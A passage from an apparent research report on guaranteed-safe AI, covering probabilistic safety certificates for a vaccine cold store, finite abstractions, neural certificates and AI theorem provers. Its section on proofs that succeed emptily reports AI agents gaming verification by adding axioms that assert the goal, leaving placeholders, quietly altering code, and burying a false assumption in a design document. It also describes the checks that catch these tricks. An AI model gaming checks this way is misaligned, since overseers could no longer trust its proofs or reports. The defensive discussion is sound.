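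Specialists also miss errors. One of Wang, Yuan and colleagues' specifications looked correct, but Lean grouped its symbols differently than a reader would, so the specification rejected every possible output. An experienced reviewer approved it, and the error was discovered only when an attempted proof failed. In another example, from Fang and colleagues' paper, the user clarifies that a 30-second period begins when a signal first crosses a threshold, but in the final formula the period begins at the start of the run.

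The better reply to the objection is that people can test a specification in several ways rather than rely on reading it. Wang, Yuan and colleagues found 14 specification errors in their 300 problems. Human review alone caught nine, attempted proofs alone caught two, and both methods caught the other three. For the nine that only the reviewer caught, the AI had already proved that the two forms of the specification agreed, because both contained the same misunderstanding.

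Amster and colleagues propose another test, in which one language model translates the formal statement into English without access to the original requirement, so it can't simply repeat it. A second model then compares the translation with the requirement. Averaged over correct and incorrect specifications, this method gave the right verdict 88–93% of the time, compared with 80–84% for a single model given both the requirement and the formula. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. On specifications in Lean, the method caught 88% of the real mismatches, while a single model given the same checklist caught 96%. In safety work, a missed mismatch is worse than a false alarm, so a team could use both methods and investigate whatever either one flags.

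The experts should therefore sign a document that includes more than the formula. For the store, it would also list the example days with their answers, the assumptions about weather and staff, and the hazards that the specification leaves out. TiCoder keeps the examples that users approve and tests later versions of the code against them, and the store's engineers could likewise rerun the example days after every change to the model. They may also need to ask the health officer new questions, as they would if they split the air temperature into two shelf temperatures.

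## Proving limits on the probability of harm

Suppose the experts chose the strictest reading of their requirement, under which the chance that the air in the store leaves its range in any 24 hours is at most 1 in 10,000. The verifier must then show that the controller meets this limit in the world model.

The same problem can be stated for any stochastic hybrid system. Given the allowed starting states, the unsafe states and a number of steps N, the task is to find a number p and prove that, from every allowed start, the system reaches an unsafe state within N steps with probability at most p. Calculating the exact probability means summing over every possible course of events, which even for the simple store is an integral over 24 random disturbances. Certificates avoid this calculation because they can be checked one step at a time.

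### The supermartingale bound

The proof uses a function V that gives every state a danger score. V needs four properties:

- It is never negative.
- It is at least L in every unsafe state.
- It is at most g in every allowed starting state.
- From any safe state, its expected value one step later is at most c higher than its value now.

The probability of reaching an unsafe state within N steps is then at most

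(g + cN)/L

To see why, imagine that the score freezes as soon as the system reaches an unsafe state. The expected score starts at g or less and rises by at most c per step, so after N steps it is at most g + cN. If p is the probability that the system has become unsafe by then, the unsafe cases contribute at least pL to the expected score, and the other cases contribute at least zero. So pL is at most g + cN, and dividing by L gives the bound.

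V is a *supermartingale certificate*, which engineers also call a stochastic barrier function. *StochasticBarrier.jl* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) states the same conditions with the score scaled so that L is 1. In a hybrid system, V can have a different formula in each mode, but the fourth condition must also hold when the mode changes. The theorem assumes that the unsafe states stay the same, so a robot that has to avoid people who are moving needs an extended version, such as the one in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026).

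Mathlib already covers much of martingale theory, so somebody could prove the theorem formally once. After that, only the four conditions would need checking for each new system.

### The vaccine store over 24 hours

The store's equation is x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + w, where w has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The store becomes unsafe when |x| reaches 1. The allowed starting states are |x| ≤ 0.1, which means temperatures within 0.3 °C of the 5 °C target.

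The simplest score is V = x². Its expected value an hour later is

E[(0.5x + w)²] = 0.25x² + 0.01

because the variance of w is 0.01. The expected rise is therefore 0.01 − 0.75x². This is largest at x = 0, so c = 0.01. V is at most 0.1² = 0.01 at the start and at least 1 in the unsafe states, so g = 0.01 and L = 1. The bound is

(0.01 + 24 × 0.01)/1 = 0.25

The proof is valid, but a 25% limit is useless to a health authority that wants 0.01%.

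A much steeper score is V = exp(25x²). Finding its expected value requires a standard formula for a normal variable w with mean 0 and variance σ², which holds if 2aσ² is less than 1:

E[exp(a(m + w)²)] = exp(am²/(1 − 2aσ²)) / √(1 − 2aσ²)

Here a = 25, σ² = 0.01 and m = 0.5x, so 1 − 2aσ² = 0.5, and the expected score an hour later is √2 exp(12.5x²). If y stands for exp(12.5x²), the score now is y² and the expected rise is √2y − y². Since y is never below 1, and the expression falls as y grows from there, the largest rise is at y = 1, which again means x = 0. The other values follow directly:

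- c = √2 − 1, or about 0.414
- g = exp(25 × 0.1²) = exp(0.25), or about 1.284
- L = exp(25), or about 72 billion

The bound is (1.284 + 24 × 0.414)/72,000,000,000, or about 1.6 in 10 billion, which is about 600,000 times stricter than the specification requires. The true probability in this model is even lower, about 1 in 10¹⁶, but approving the store does not require knowing it.

Since the bound grows only in proportion to N, it is still about 5 in 100 million for a whole year. An hourly equation can miss short rises, but the bound is also small for a minute-by-minute version that agrees with it. That version has 1,440 steps a day, but c falls to about 0.0077, so the daily bound is 1.7 in 10 billion. The proof relies heavily on the noise in the model. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.15 instead of 0.1, the expected value of this V would be infinite and the proof would fail.

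### Why choosing V is hard

Both proofs describe the same store and controller, and only the score differs. Other scores give very different limits:

| V | Largest expected rise per hour (c) | Score at the limit (L) | Bound for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.01 | 1 | 25% |
| x⁴ | 0.00036 | 1 | 0.9% |
| x¹⁰ | 0.000001 | 1 | 2 in 100,000 |
| exp(25x²) | 0.414 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 in 10 billion |
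| exp(35x²) | 2.5 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 4 in 10¹⁴ |
| exp(40x²) | More than L | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | None |

A good score stays low where the system spends its time and climbs steeply towards the unsafe states. If it climbs too steeply, rare large disturbances dominate its expected value, which starts to happen somewhere between exp(35x²) and exp(40x²). A person can find that limit by trial and error in one dimension, but with six interacting quantities there is no obvious shape to try, and the fourth condition still has to hold at each of infinitely many states.

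Software makes the search manageable by restricting V to one family of functions. A common choice is polynomials that are sums of squares, because a sum of squares can't be negative and a standard optimisation method can search for the best one. Another is functions that are constant within each cell of a grid, which reduces the problem to linear programming. Mazouz and colleagues offer both in an open-source toolbox. They tested it over ten steps on more than 30 cases with one to six continuous state variables. It was 5 to 1,000 times faster than its closest competitor and could use polynomials of degree 30. The grid-based functions generally gave better bounds, and for a vehicle with four state variables they gave a useful bound when polynomials did not. The toolbox handles only normally distributed noise that adds to the state.

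### When the probabilities are unknown

If the world model is nondeterministic, the fourth condition has to hold for every possibility the model allows. The resulting bound holds even if an opponent trying to spoil the vaccine could see the temperature each hour and pick the worst option. *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025) develops such bounds for systems in which each state has a set of possible successors.

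A proof can cover a range of cooling behaviour without weakening the bound. The library's cooling unit leaves between 40 and 55% of a deviation x after an hour. If k is the share that remains, the expected value of exp(25x²) an hour later is √2 exp(50k²x²). For every k up to 0.59, its largest expected rise is still 0.414, at x = 0. The bound of 1.6 in 10 billion therefore holds even if k changes unpredictably every hour. It would also hold for a replacement compressor in the same range, without a new search.

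If the compressor sometimes weakens and leaves up to 80%, the old score no longer works, but V = exp(12x²) still works. This V gives c ≈ 0.147 and a bound of about 3 in 100,000, which still meets the specification. The store is now a small hybrid system with a strong mode and a weak mode, and the proof covers every pattern of switching between them.

If staff can leave the door open in any hour, adding up to 0.9 °C each time, the worst-case probability of the temperature leaving the range within a day is about 0.5%. That is fifty times the limit, so the specification is false and no V can prove it.

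The engineers can't tell from a failed search alone whether the specification is false or V is just hard to find. Two lines of theory help a little. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, conditions of this type are necessary as well as sufficient, so a suitable function exists whenever the property holds. A search restricted to polynomials may still miss it. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) gives conditions for proving that a system stays safe with *at most* some probability. With such a proof, the engineers would know to stop searching and fit the door alarm.

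### Dividing the states into cells

The main alternative to searching for V is *finite abstraction*, which replaces the continuous range of states with a finite number of cells.

For the store, the cells could be ten temperature bands of 0.6 °C each. If the air is between 5.0 and 5.6 °C, the expected temperature an hour later is between 5.0 and 5.3 °C. The chance that the air is then in the same band is between 48 and 68%, depending on where in the band it started, and the chance that it is in the next band up is between 2 and 16%. Software calculates such an interval for every pair of bands, then works backwards from the last hour. For each band and each number of hours left, it uses the probabilities within the intervals that make the risk as high as possible. After 24 rounds, it has an upper limit on the risk from every starting band.

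If the controller can choose between actions, the table has a set of intervals for each action, and the software can also pick the safest action. This model is called an *interval Markov decision process*. Nondeterminism is easy to add because the calculation already uses the worst case.

The method can be too pessimistic, because the worst values in two intervals may belong to different temperatures and could never occur together. Smaller cells reduce the problem. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) proposes a richer abstraction, based on clusters of cells, that gives tighter bounds. Even so, Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024), in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, describe barrier functions as usually more pessimistic than finite abstraction. Finite abstraction is a good choice when the system has few dimensions, or when the specification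 is complicated and the designer also wants a controller.

Its main weakness is how much memory it needs. With ten cells per dimension, a system with n dimensions has 10ⁿ cells, and a full table for one action needs a lower and an upper limit for every ordered pair of cells. The table therefore holds 200 numbers for one dimension, 2 million for three and 2 trillion for six.

If the random disturbances in different dimensions are independent, software can store the probabilities for each dimension separately. Six dimensions then need only about 120 million numbers. Mathiesen and colleagues applied this method to a seven-dimensional system using 2.3 gigabytes of memory, where a full table would have needed about 70 terabytes. The independence assumption fails if one heatwave disturbs several temperatures at once, unless the outdoor temperature is one of the dimensions.

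### Learned certificates

*VeRecycle* (2025), a paper on reusing certificates after a system changes, notes that certificates are hard to construct by hand when the dynamics are nonlinear or the controller is a neural network. An alternative is to train a second neural network to be V. Researchers call the result a *neural certificate*.

Many of them prove a *reach-avoid* property, which means that the system reaches a goal before it reaches an unsafe state. V then has to fall on average at every step until the system reaches the goal. For the store, the goal might be to return to within 0.6 °C of the target after a delivery has warmed the air to 6.5 °C. Outside that goal, exp(25x²) falls by at least 0.38 an hour on average. It is about 518 at 6.5 °C and would have to climb to 72 billion before the air left the range, so the probability that the air leaves the range before reaching the goal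 is at most 518 divided by 72 billion, or about 7 in a billion. This bound has no time limit because V doesn't rise on average.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, find V with a loop between two programs:

1. The learner trains a network to meet the conditions at many sample states.
2. The verifier divides all the states into cells and tests the conditions at one point in each. It adds a safety margin for the rest of the cell, based on how fast the functions involved can change.
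3. If the conditions fail at the point itself, V is wrong, and the verifier returns the point to the learner as a counterexample.
4. If only the margin causes the failure, the verifier splits the cell into smaller ones and tries again.
5. When every cell passes, the network is a valid certificate.

The learner also adjusts the controller, so the loop can end with one that is easier to certify than the original.

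This method used to fail when the limit was strict. To prove a success probability of 99.9999%, V has to rise from 1 to at least a million, and such a steep function needs large margins and therefore very small cells. Badings and colleagues had the network learn the logarithm of V instead. In the store, the logarithm of exp(25x²) is 25x², which rises only from 0 to 25. With this change and a better way to calculate the margins, they proved 99.9999% for all four of their two-dimensional problems, usually in one to three minutes. Without these improvements, their version never proved more than 99.9% and failed completely on one problem.

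*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) builds the check into training. Its software calculates limits on the network's output over each cell and adds up the worst possible violations. If training brings the total to zero, the certificate is valid everywhere and needs no separate check. This worked for continuous-time systems with up to five dimensions.

Reinforcement learning might supply certificates with almost no extra work. It often trains a *value function*, which estimates the future reward from each state. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a suitable reward this function contains a valid certificate. So far the idea has been tested only on a small grid world, and it covers only properties that hold with probability 1. With normally distributed noise, the air in the store will eventually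 leave its range, so such a certificate could prove that the air always returns to the range but couldn't put a limit on the risk of it leaving within a day. According to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), the field still needs certificates with probability limits for more general specifications, and well-maintained software to compute them.

### Sampling with a confidence level

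The simplest way to estimate a risk is to run the model many times. If 30,000 simulated days pass without a breach, the probability of a breach on a given day is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many dimensions the system has, so sampling may be the only practical option for a very large model with a moderate risk limit.

Sampling requires a lot of simulation when the limit is strict. Supporting the figure of 1.6 in 10 billion would take about 19 billion simulated days. The result also applies only to the starting states that were simulated, and random runs are unlikely to find the worst-case behavior of a door or a weakening compressor. To cover these cases, an engineer needs one of the other methods or a combination of them.

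*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) combines sampling with cells for systems whose equations are unknown. The method still requires knowing how much a small change in the current state can alter the next one. The software takes the recorded transitions that began in a cell and widens each outcome to cover every other starting point in that cell. It then counts how many outcomes certainly landed in each destination and how many possibly did. A standard statistical formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, turns these counts into upper and lower limits on the probability of reaching each destination.

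All these limits have to be right at the same time. In the largest example, the software had to split a 5% chance of error across roughly two billion limits. The number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of limits, so for a transition that never occurs in the data, two billion simultaneous limits require about eight times as many samples as one.

The 95% confidence is separate from the probability that the system succeeds. For a specification of 1 in 10,000, a 5% chance that the analysis is wrong seems far too high. By the same reasoning, reducing that chance to one in a million would take only about 45% more samples, so a safety-critical user should probably insist on the lower figure.

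### The largest systems so far

| System | Work | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three dimensions, neural controller | Badings and colleagues | 8 minutes | Reaches the goal safely with probability at least 99.9999% |
| Four dimensions, neural controller | Badings and colleagues | Up to 90 minutes | At least 99.99%, in 5 of 10 attempts |
| Four-dimensional robot, known only from data | Nazeri and colleagues | 2.3 hours to build the abstraction | Reaches the goal with probability at least 86.8%, with 95% confidence |
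| Four-dimensional cart balancing a pole, modelled by a neural network | Mathiesen and colleagues | 13 minutes | Stays safe with probability at least 0.4%, on average over the starting cells |
| Seven dimensions, linear equations, no control choices | Mathiesen and colleagues | 3.9 hours | Stays safe for ten steps with probability at least 95.2%, on average |

The number of dimensions is a poor guide to difficulty. The seven-dimensional system, which was linear, got a useful bound, while the four-dimensional cart got almost none. The cart's average upper limit was about 77%, so its true chance of staying safe could have been almost anything below that. More data can also matter more than a better method. The bound for Nazeri and colleagues' robot rose from 50.2% with 1,000 samples for each combination of cell and action to 78.8% with 5,000 and 86.8% with 25,000.

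Kong and colleagues report a method that reaches at least ten dimensions, but its guarantee is weaker. It trains the certificate on sampled states and shows, with high confidence, that the conditions hold everywhere except in a region of small volume. Nothing is guaranteed inside that region, which could still contain the states that lead to harm, so this result shouldn't be ranked with the five-dimensional one.

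Few of these examples test the switching between modes that makes a system hybrid. The randomly switching system in Mathiesen and colleagues' experiments had only two dimensions, and its average lower bound was 41%.

Every method that covers all states needs much more computation as the number of dimensions grows. Finite abstraction needs more cells. A neural network can represent V in many dimensions, but it still has to be checked everywhere, and the usual checks also divide the states into cells. Polynomials need more coefficients: one of degree 10 has 11 coefficients in one variable, 8,008 in six and about 30 million in twenty. More powerful computers help little. With ten cells per dimension, a full table grows a hundredfold with each added dimension, so a machine with a thousand times more memory could handle only one more dimension, or perhaps two, while a national power grid has thousands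 of variables.

### Proving the parts separately

Proving limits for small components and then combining them avoids this growth. This is easy when the components don't affect each other. If each of 1,000 vaccine stores has a probability of at most 1.6 in 10 billion of leaving its range on a given day, the probability that any of them does is at most 1,000 times that, or 1.6 in 10 million. A single grid covering all the stores, with ten divisions for each, would need 10¹⁰⁰⁰ cells.

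Unlike multiplying probabilities, adding the limits is valid even if the same weather affects every store, provided that each store's own model is right.

Components that affect each other need contracts. For example, two neighbouring cold rooms might each follow the store's equation, with 10% of one room's deviation also passing through the wall to the other every hour. The proof for the first room assumes only that the second is within its range, so the second room's influence becomes a nondeterministic disturbance of at most 0.1 in units of x, or 0.3 °C. With V = exp(25x²), c rises from 0.414 to about 141, and the bound for one room is about 5 in 100 million.

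The second room's proof makes the same assumption about the first. Both assumptions hold until one of the rooms leaves its range, so the chance that either room fails within the day is at most the sum of the two bounds, which is just under 1 in 10 million. This method avoids analysing the two rooms as a single two-dimensional system.

This works because the wall is a good insulator. If 40% of each room's deviation passed to the other, the contract would have to allow for a neighbour that stays at the edge of its range all day. The first room would then settle at about 7.4 °C, with a 4% chance of being above 8 °C in any hour, and the proof would be useless. If the two rooms' disturbances were independent, the real risk would be only about 2 in 100 million per hour, because a warm neighbour also cools down, which the contract doesn't take into account.

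There are several rules for combining abstractions of stochastic systems, and Nazeri and colleagues note that how useful these rules are depends on the size of the subsystems and how they are connected. Closely connected parts have to stay in one component, and current methods can give a guarantee covering every state only if that component has no more than about four to seven dimensions. Engineers can choose some of the connections, though. A better-insulated wall between the two rooms would make the separate proofs work again.

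## Scaling proof search with AI

A guarantee for a large system would consist of many proofs, at least one for each component and each connection between components. Few people can write formal proofs, so the agenda relies on AI to find most of them.

### How an AI prover works

The contract for the air in the vaccine store makes a small example. Air within 2.7 °C of the target has to stay within 2.7 °C, as long as outside influences change it by at most 1.2 °C in an hour. If d stands for the outside influences, in the same units as x, the goal is to prove:

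if |x| ≤ 0.9 and |d| ≤ 0.4, then |0.55x + d| ≤ 0.9

A language model proposes one step at a time, and the proof checker accepts or rejects it:

1. The model proposes splitting the sum, because |0.55x + d| is never more than 0.55|x| + |d|. The checker accepts this, and it remains to prove that 0.55|x| + |d| ≤ 0.9.
2. The model proposes replacing |d| with 0.3. The checker rejects this, because |d| can be as high as 0.4.
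3. The model proposes replacing |x| with 1 and |d| with 0.4. The checker accepts this, since |x| is never above 1. But it leaves 0.95 ≤ 0.9, which is false, so the model has to go back.
4. The model replaces |x| with 0.9 instead. This leaves 0.895 ≤ 0.9, which is true, and the proof is complete.

Existing software can prove something this simple without AI. Harder theorems need the same loop, but with far more steps and dead ends.

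Developers train the model on its successful proofs, using the goals it reached and the steps that worked there, which makes it more likely to propose similar steps. They then let it retry the theorems it failed to prove. The loop stalls if the theorems are so hard that the model never proves any, because it has no successes to learn from.

Some provers still search step by step. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes one for theorems about seL4, in which a specially trained model proposes steps and fixed rules repair mistakes in them. But general coding agents now do well with much less guidance. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 a whole theorem at a time and did not restrict how it wrote the proof. If the checker rejected the proof, their software sent back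 the line that failed, the error message and what remained to prove. The agent could retry up to 30 times.

### Szegedy's training loop

Szegedy's plan to have AI translate mathematical texts would give a prover a large supply of theorems to train on. Dalrymple and colleagues adopted it in 2024 as a way to build an expert-level prover:

1. A language model indexes the mathematics and computer science literature, so that the other AI systems can look things up in it.
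2. A translator extracts definitions and theorems from the texts and writes them in formal language. It learns at first from translations that people have checked, and from translating statements into formal language and back to see whether they still match.
3. A prover learns from the formal proofs that already exist.
4. The translator and prover then train together. The translator formalises a theorem, and the prover tries to prove it, sometimes using the proof in the text as a sketch.
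5. If the prover succeeds, it trains on the new proof. The translator trains on its translation only if the formal theorem also helps to prove other theorems, as the original does.

The usefulness test in step 5 is needed because bad translations can be very easy to prove. If the translator turned a deep theorem about prime numbers into "every prime number equals itself", the prover would succeed immediately, but the result wouldn't help prove anything else.

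This test depends on theorems building on one another, so it doesn't help with safety specifications such as "the store's air stays below 8 °C", which no later results build on.

Dalrymple and colleagues also expected such a prover to be fairly safe to train. Its training data would cover only mathematics and computer science, and its only action would be to add proved facts to a library. Kan and colleagues instead used a general-purpose model with broad knowledge of the world and the ability to run commands on a computer. They had to block commands that delete files, and they cut off internet access so that the agent couldn't look up the original proofs. The checker still rejects false proofs from such an agent, but the agent lacks the isolation that Dalrymple and colleagues relied on.

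### From competition problems to research

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof followed part of Szegedy's plan. A language model translated a large collection of problems into Lean, and the prover practised on them. In July 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, taking up to three days on a problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in April 2025, split hard theorems into smaller goals and proved those separately. It solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of problems from a university competition. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that another system, Seed-Prover, had solved more than half of PutnamBench by August.

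AI provers have since moved on to major open problems. In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two spaces can match continuously without matching smoothly, but the conjecture was that this never happens with the four-dimensional sphere. The model constructed a counterexample, and a proof in Lean confirms that one exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) cites a public build report showing that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms and skips no steps.

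The Lean proof covers only part of the papers. It leaves out their result that there are infinitely many such spheres, and it doesn't use the lead paper's argument, which relies on a tool called Khovanov homology. Morrison helped develop the approach behind that argument, but joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that it might be "nonsense" without a Lean proof. Morrison has set up a public project where other people's AI agents can help formalise the argument.

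In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, reported on a "deluge" of 377 OpenAI proofs. Mathematicians can't read difficult proofs that quickly, so it matters more which proofs a checker has accepted.

These results leave little doubt that AI can find very hard formal proofs. But the statement of a theorem about new software can depend on thousands of lines of definitions, and people haven't had decades to agree on what it means, as mathematicians had with the Poincaré conjecture.

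### Verified code

In verified code generation, an AI writes a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification. The difficulty depends on the language. *AlgoVeri* (2026) contrasts Dafny and Verus, a verifier for Rust, with Lean. In Dafny and Verus, the AI adds hints to the program and an automatic solver completes the proof, so writing the hints correctly is much of the difficulty. In Lean, as in Rocq and Isabelle, the AI has to search for the proof itself.

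Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models from 2025 on short functions. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses whole projects, in which the functions depend on one another and the AI has to prove every specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich directed Claude agents that verified xv6, a complete operating system kernel that universities use for teaching (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). Kan and colleagues ran their main test on Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs that run at the same time and share memory.

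| Experiment | Task | Size | Success | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Write functions and prove them correct | Mostly one function, under 100 lines | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean, counting a task if any model solved it | Usually 5 attempts per model |
| Kan and colleagues | Prove the library's theorems again, without the original proofs | 4,257 theorems in Rocq | 100% | 321 seconds per theorem on average |
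| Ye and colleagues | Write and prove whole projects | 43 projects in Lean, with an average of 17 functions and 63 specifications | 27 projects complete, 87% of specifications proved | At most 90 minutes per project |
| Kaashoek and Zeldovich | Prove an existing kernel correct | 6,657 lines of code, proved in Rocq | Complete | 102 days |

Kan and colleagues paid a flat subscription, so time is the best available measure of cost. Their proofs about Iris took about 380 hours of model time in total, and the hardest took 4.7 hours.

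The success rates go out of date quickly. In an older test, the AI only has to add the missing hints to a finished Dafny program. The best result on that test rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later. Ye and colleagues' best agent used GPT-5.5, which is no longer OpenAI's strongest model.

The perfect score on Iris is impressive, because a single proof there can take an expert days. But Iris's developers had spent more than a decade dividing the subject into theorems of manageable size, and Kan and colleagues removed only the proofs, leaving that division in place. The agent does much better on smaller theorems. An unfinished Lean version of Iris states some of the same material as 72 small theorems instead of 49 larger ones, and the agent proved 90% of the smaller theorems at the first attempt, compared with 76% of the larger ones. Weaker models also have more trouble with long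 proofs. The open model Kimi K2.6 took seven times as long as Claude but proved all 40 theorems in a set with short proofs. It often failed when a proof needed more than about 50 lines.

In Ye and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 had to find the structure itself. It succeeded on 87% of specifications and completed 27 of the 43 projects. Its failures were concentrated in the hardest projects, where many specifications depended on the same few *invariants*, facts that stay true however the program runs, and the agent hadn't found them. If the failures had instead been spread at random, it would have completed a project of average size only about once in 5,000 attempts.

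In the projects that agents completed, helper theorems typically made up about 70% of the proof text, and most of them helped prove several specifications. The other agents proved a specification 84% of the time when it needed no helper theorems and 51% of the time when it needed a chain of four or more.

### A complete operating system

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem is about what a user sees on the screen. If the user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few permitted error messages. The theorem also covers several other commands, programs running simultaneously on eight processor cores, and power cuts at any moment. It applies to the exact bytes that the computer loads, so no one has to trust the software that produced them.

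This is a small example of guaranteed-safe AI's three components, although the verified system isn't an AI. The world model is an official description of the RISC-V processor, with added models of memory, devices and power failures. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared it with a software emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip. The model is nondeterministic, for example about which core acts next, but includes no probabilities. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will respond, only that any response will be permitted.

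Attempting the proof revealed 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs, and one in the official processor model. One bug had escaped testing because xv6's developers had tested the kernel only on an emulator, which starts with a different setting from the one in the processor's specification. The kernel would have failed on a processor that followed the specification.

The agents wrote almost 1.3 million lines of Rocq. The kernel alone took about 109 lines of proofs and definitions per line of code. Whenever a small change to the source code shifted addresses throughout the compiled program, the agents repaired all the proofs within several hours. This is encouraging for ARIA, which wants small changes to need only small amounts of new proof, although several hours may still be a lot for a trivial edit.

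People had to supply much of the structure. When the agents worked on the file system, they wrote every specification in terms of raw disk blocks, and the proofs became unmanageable. Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them introduce files and directories as concepts, and the agents then finished the job. On several other tasks, the agents kept adding theorems for days without getting closer to the goal. Each time, the researchers discarded the work and wrote a more precise request. Their instructions were about three times as long as their paper.

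Some of this guidance may soon come from AI as well. One agent had been stuck on a redesign for two days when Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked two other agents to review its plan. The review took about ten rounds over a few hours, and the first agent then finished the proofs in about two hours. They also found that the more capable Claude Fable was good at directing large changes, while cheaper models could handle individual proofs.

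### Physical systems

None of the experiments in the table involves a probability of harm or a continuous physical process. For the vaccine store, an AI prover would have to find a danger score V and prove that it meets the four conditions of a supermartingale certificate.

Proving the conditions is easy for a store with one temperature, but each added dimension requires more computation, and a better language model doesn't change that. AI could help more by finding a better score, or a way to divide the system into parts with simple contracts. That requires the ability to choose a good structure before starting on the details, which the agents lacked when they worked on xv6. The Poincaré result suggests that the strongest models may be better at this, since disproving the conjecture required constructing a suitable space as well as checking steps. But there is no comparable evidence yet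 for stochastic hybrid systems.

### Proofs that succeed emptily

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a particular statement, but the result can still be worthless. An AI under pressure to finish can produce a worthless result in several ways, even without intending to deceive anyone.

A weak specification is the simplest case. Bursuc and colleagues checked a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. Ordinary tests can catch some of these. *AxDafny* (2026) describes software that runs verified programs on the tests from a programming benchmark, because a program that passes verification but fails a test probably has a bad specification. For the vaccine store, engineers could also run the prover on a controller that never turns on the cooling, and if the prover verifies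 it, the specification is too weak.

A specification can also be impossible to meet, in which case the prover wastes time on it and its failure can look like a lack of skill. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification, or that the supplied program violated it. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

A theorem can look strong but rest on a false assumption. At one stage, the xv6 project had a theorem that files survive a crash, but it was useless because it assumed that the computer always restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full, and they found out only when they asked whether all the work was finished. To catch such problems, people need to audit everything that the final statement depends on, including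 its assumptions. For the xv6 theorem, this means about 4,600 lines of definitions and 21,000 lines of processor model, which is a lot but far less than the whole proof. The specifications of individual functions needed less scrutiny, because a bad one would usually have made the final proof fail.

An *axiom* is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. If an AI can't prove that the store stays in range, it can add "the store stays in range" as an axiom and finish in one line. Similarly, an agent working on xv6 couldn't prove a function correct because of a kernel bug it hadn't noticed, so it changed the code and added an axiom. Most proof systems also have a placeholder for unfinished proofs, which an AI can leave in place. Rocq can list every axiom behind a theorem, which takes 17 minutes for xv6. Ye and colleagues reject any proof that relies on an axiom outside an approved list.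 Kan and colleagues block placeholders and new axioms as their agent writes them, and check that it hasn't deleted or altered the theorems it was supposed to prove.

The AI can also change the program to make the proof easier, which is sometimes acceptable. In five cases, Ye and colleagues' agents replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one, and then proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 for the original algorithms. If speed matters, the specification or a separate test has to require it. A worse trick is to use a feature of Lean that makes the computer run different code from the code the proof covers.

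Ye and colleagues catch unauthorised changes by copying only the parts that the agent may edit into a clean version of the project and checking that version. They also use other software and a language model to look for known tricks. Of the specifications that their best agent failed to prove, 14% failed because these safeguards rejected the proof as cheating. The world model of a physical system needs the same protection. A prover that could reduce the noise in the store's equation from 0.15 to 0.1 would make the proof much easier without making the vaccine any safer.

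### What would count as success

This milestone should count as met only if an AI prover proves safety for complete systems that its developers didn't choose. Independent teams would write the models and specifications in advance and lock them. The AI would have to find the invariants and helper theorems itself, and the results should report the hours of human help. Kan and colleagues' experiment falls short of this standard because it leaves out the hardest part, and the xv6 project falls short because it needed too much guidance.

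The test would need dozens of systems, with every failure reported, because a single success is weak evidence about how the prover will do on the next system. Some systems should contain deliberate faults, for which the prover should produce counterexamples. The prover should also have to repair its proofs after small changes, with effort that depends mainly on the size of the change.

For software, a good candidate is the verified firewall that Dalrymple suggested in ARIA's 2025 interview as a first demonstration of the programme's tools. It would protect connections over the open internet between pieces of critical infrastructure, so it would have to work outside a laboratory.

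For physical systems, the vaccine store could come in three versions: one room with a steady controller, then one room with a switching compressor and random deliveries, then a building with ten connected rooms. The prover would have to prove a useful limit on the probability of harm for each. The ten-room building is the most important test because it has more dimensions than current methods can handle as a single system. The AI would have to find contracts between the rooms that are loose enough to be true but tight enough to prove a useful limit for the whole building. If doubling the number of rooms only doubled the computing time, that would be good reason to expect the method to work for much larger systems.

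## Making checkers fast and trustworthy

An AI prover is only useful if a checker can verify its proofs as fast as it produces them. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of proof checkers, Lean's official checker needs about 34 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib. If a thousand AI agents each made ten changes a day to a project of that size, and every change required a full check, 234 processors would have to run continuously.

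A checker for guaranteed-safe AI has to be fast, use many processors at once and avoid repeating work after a small change. It also has to be correct, since every guarantee depends on it. These aims conflict to some extent, because the features that make a checker fast add code that can contain errors.

### Answers that come with evidence

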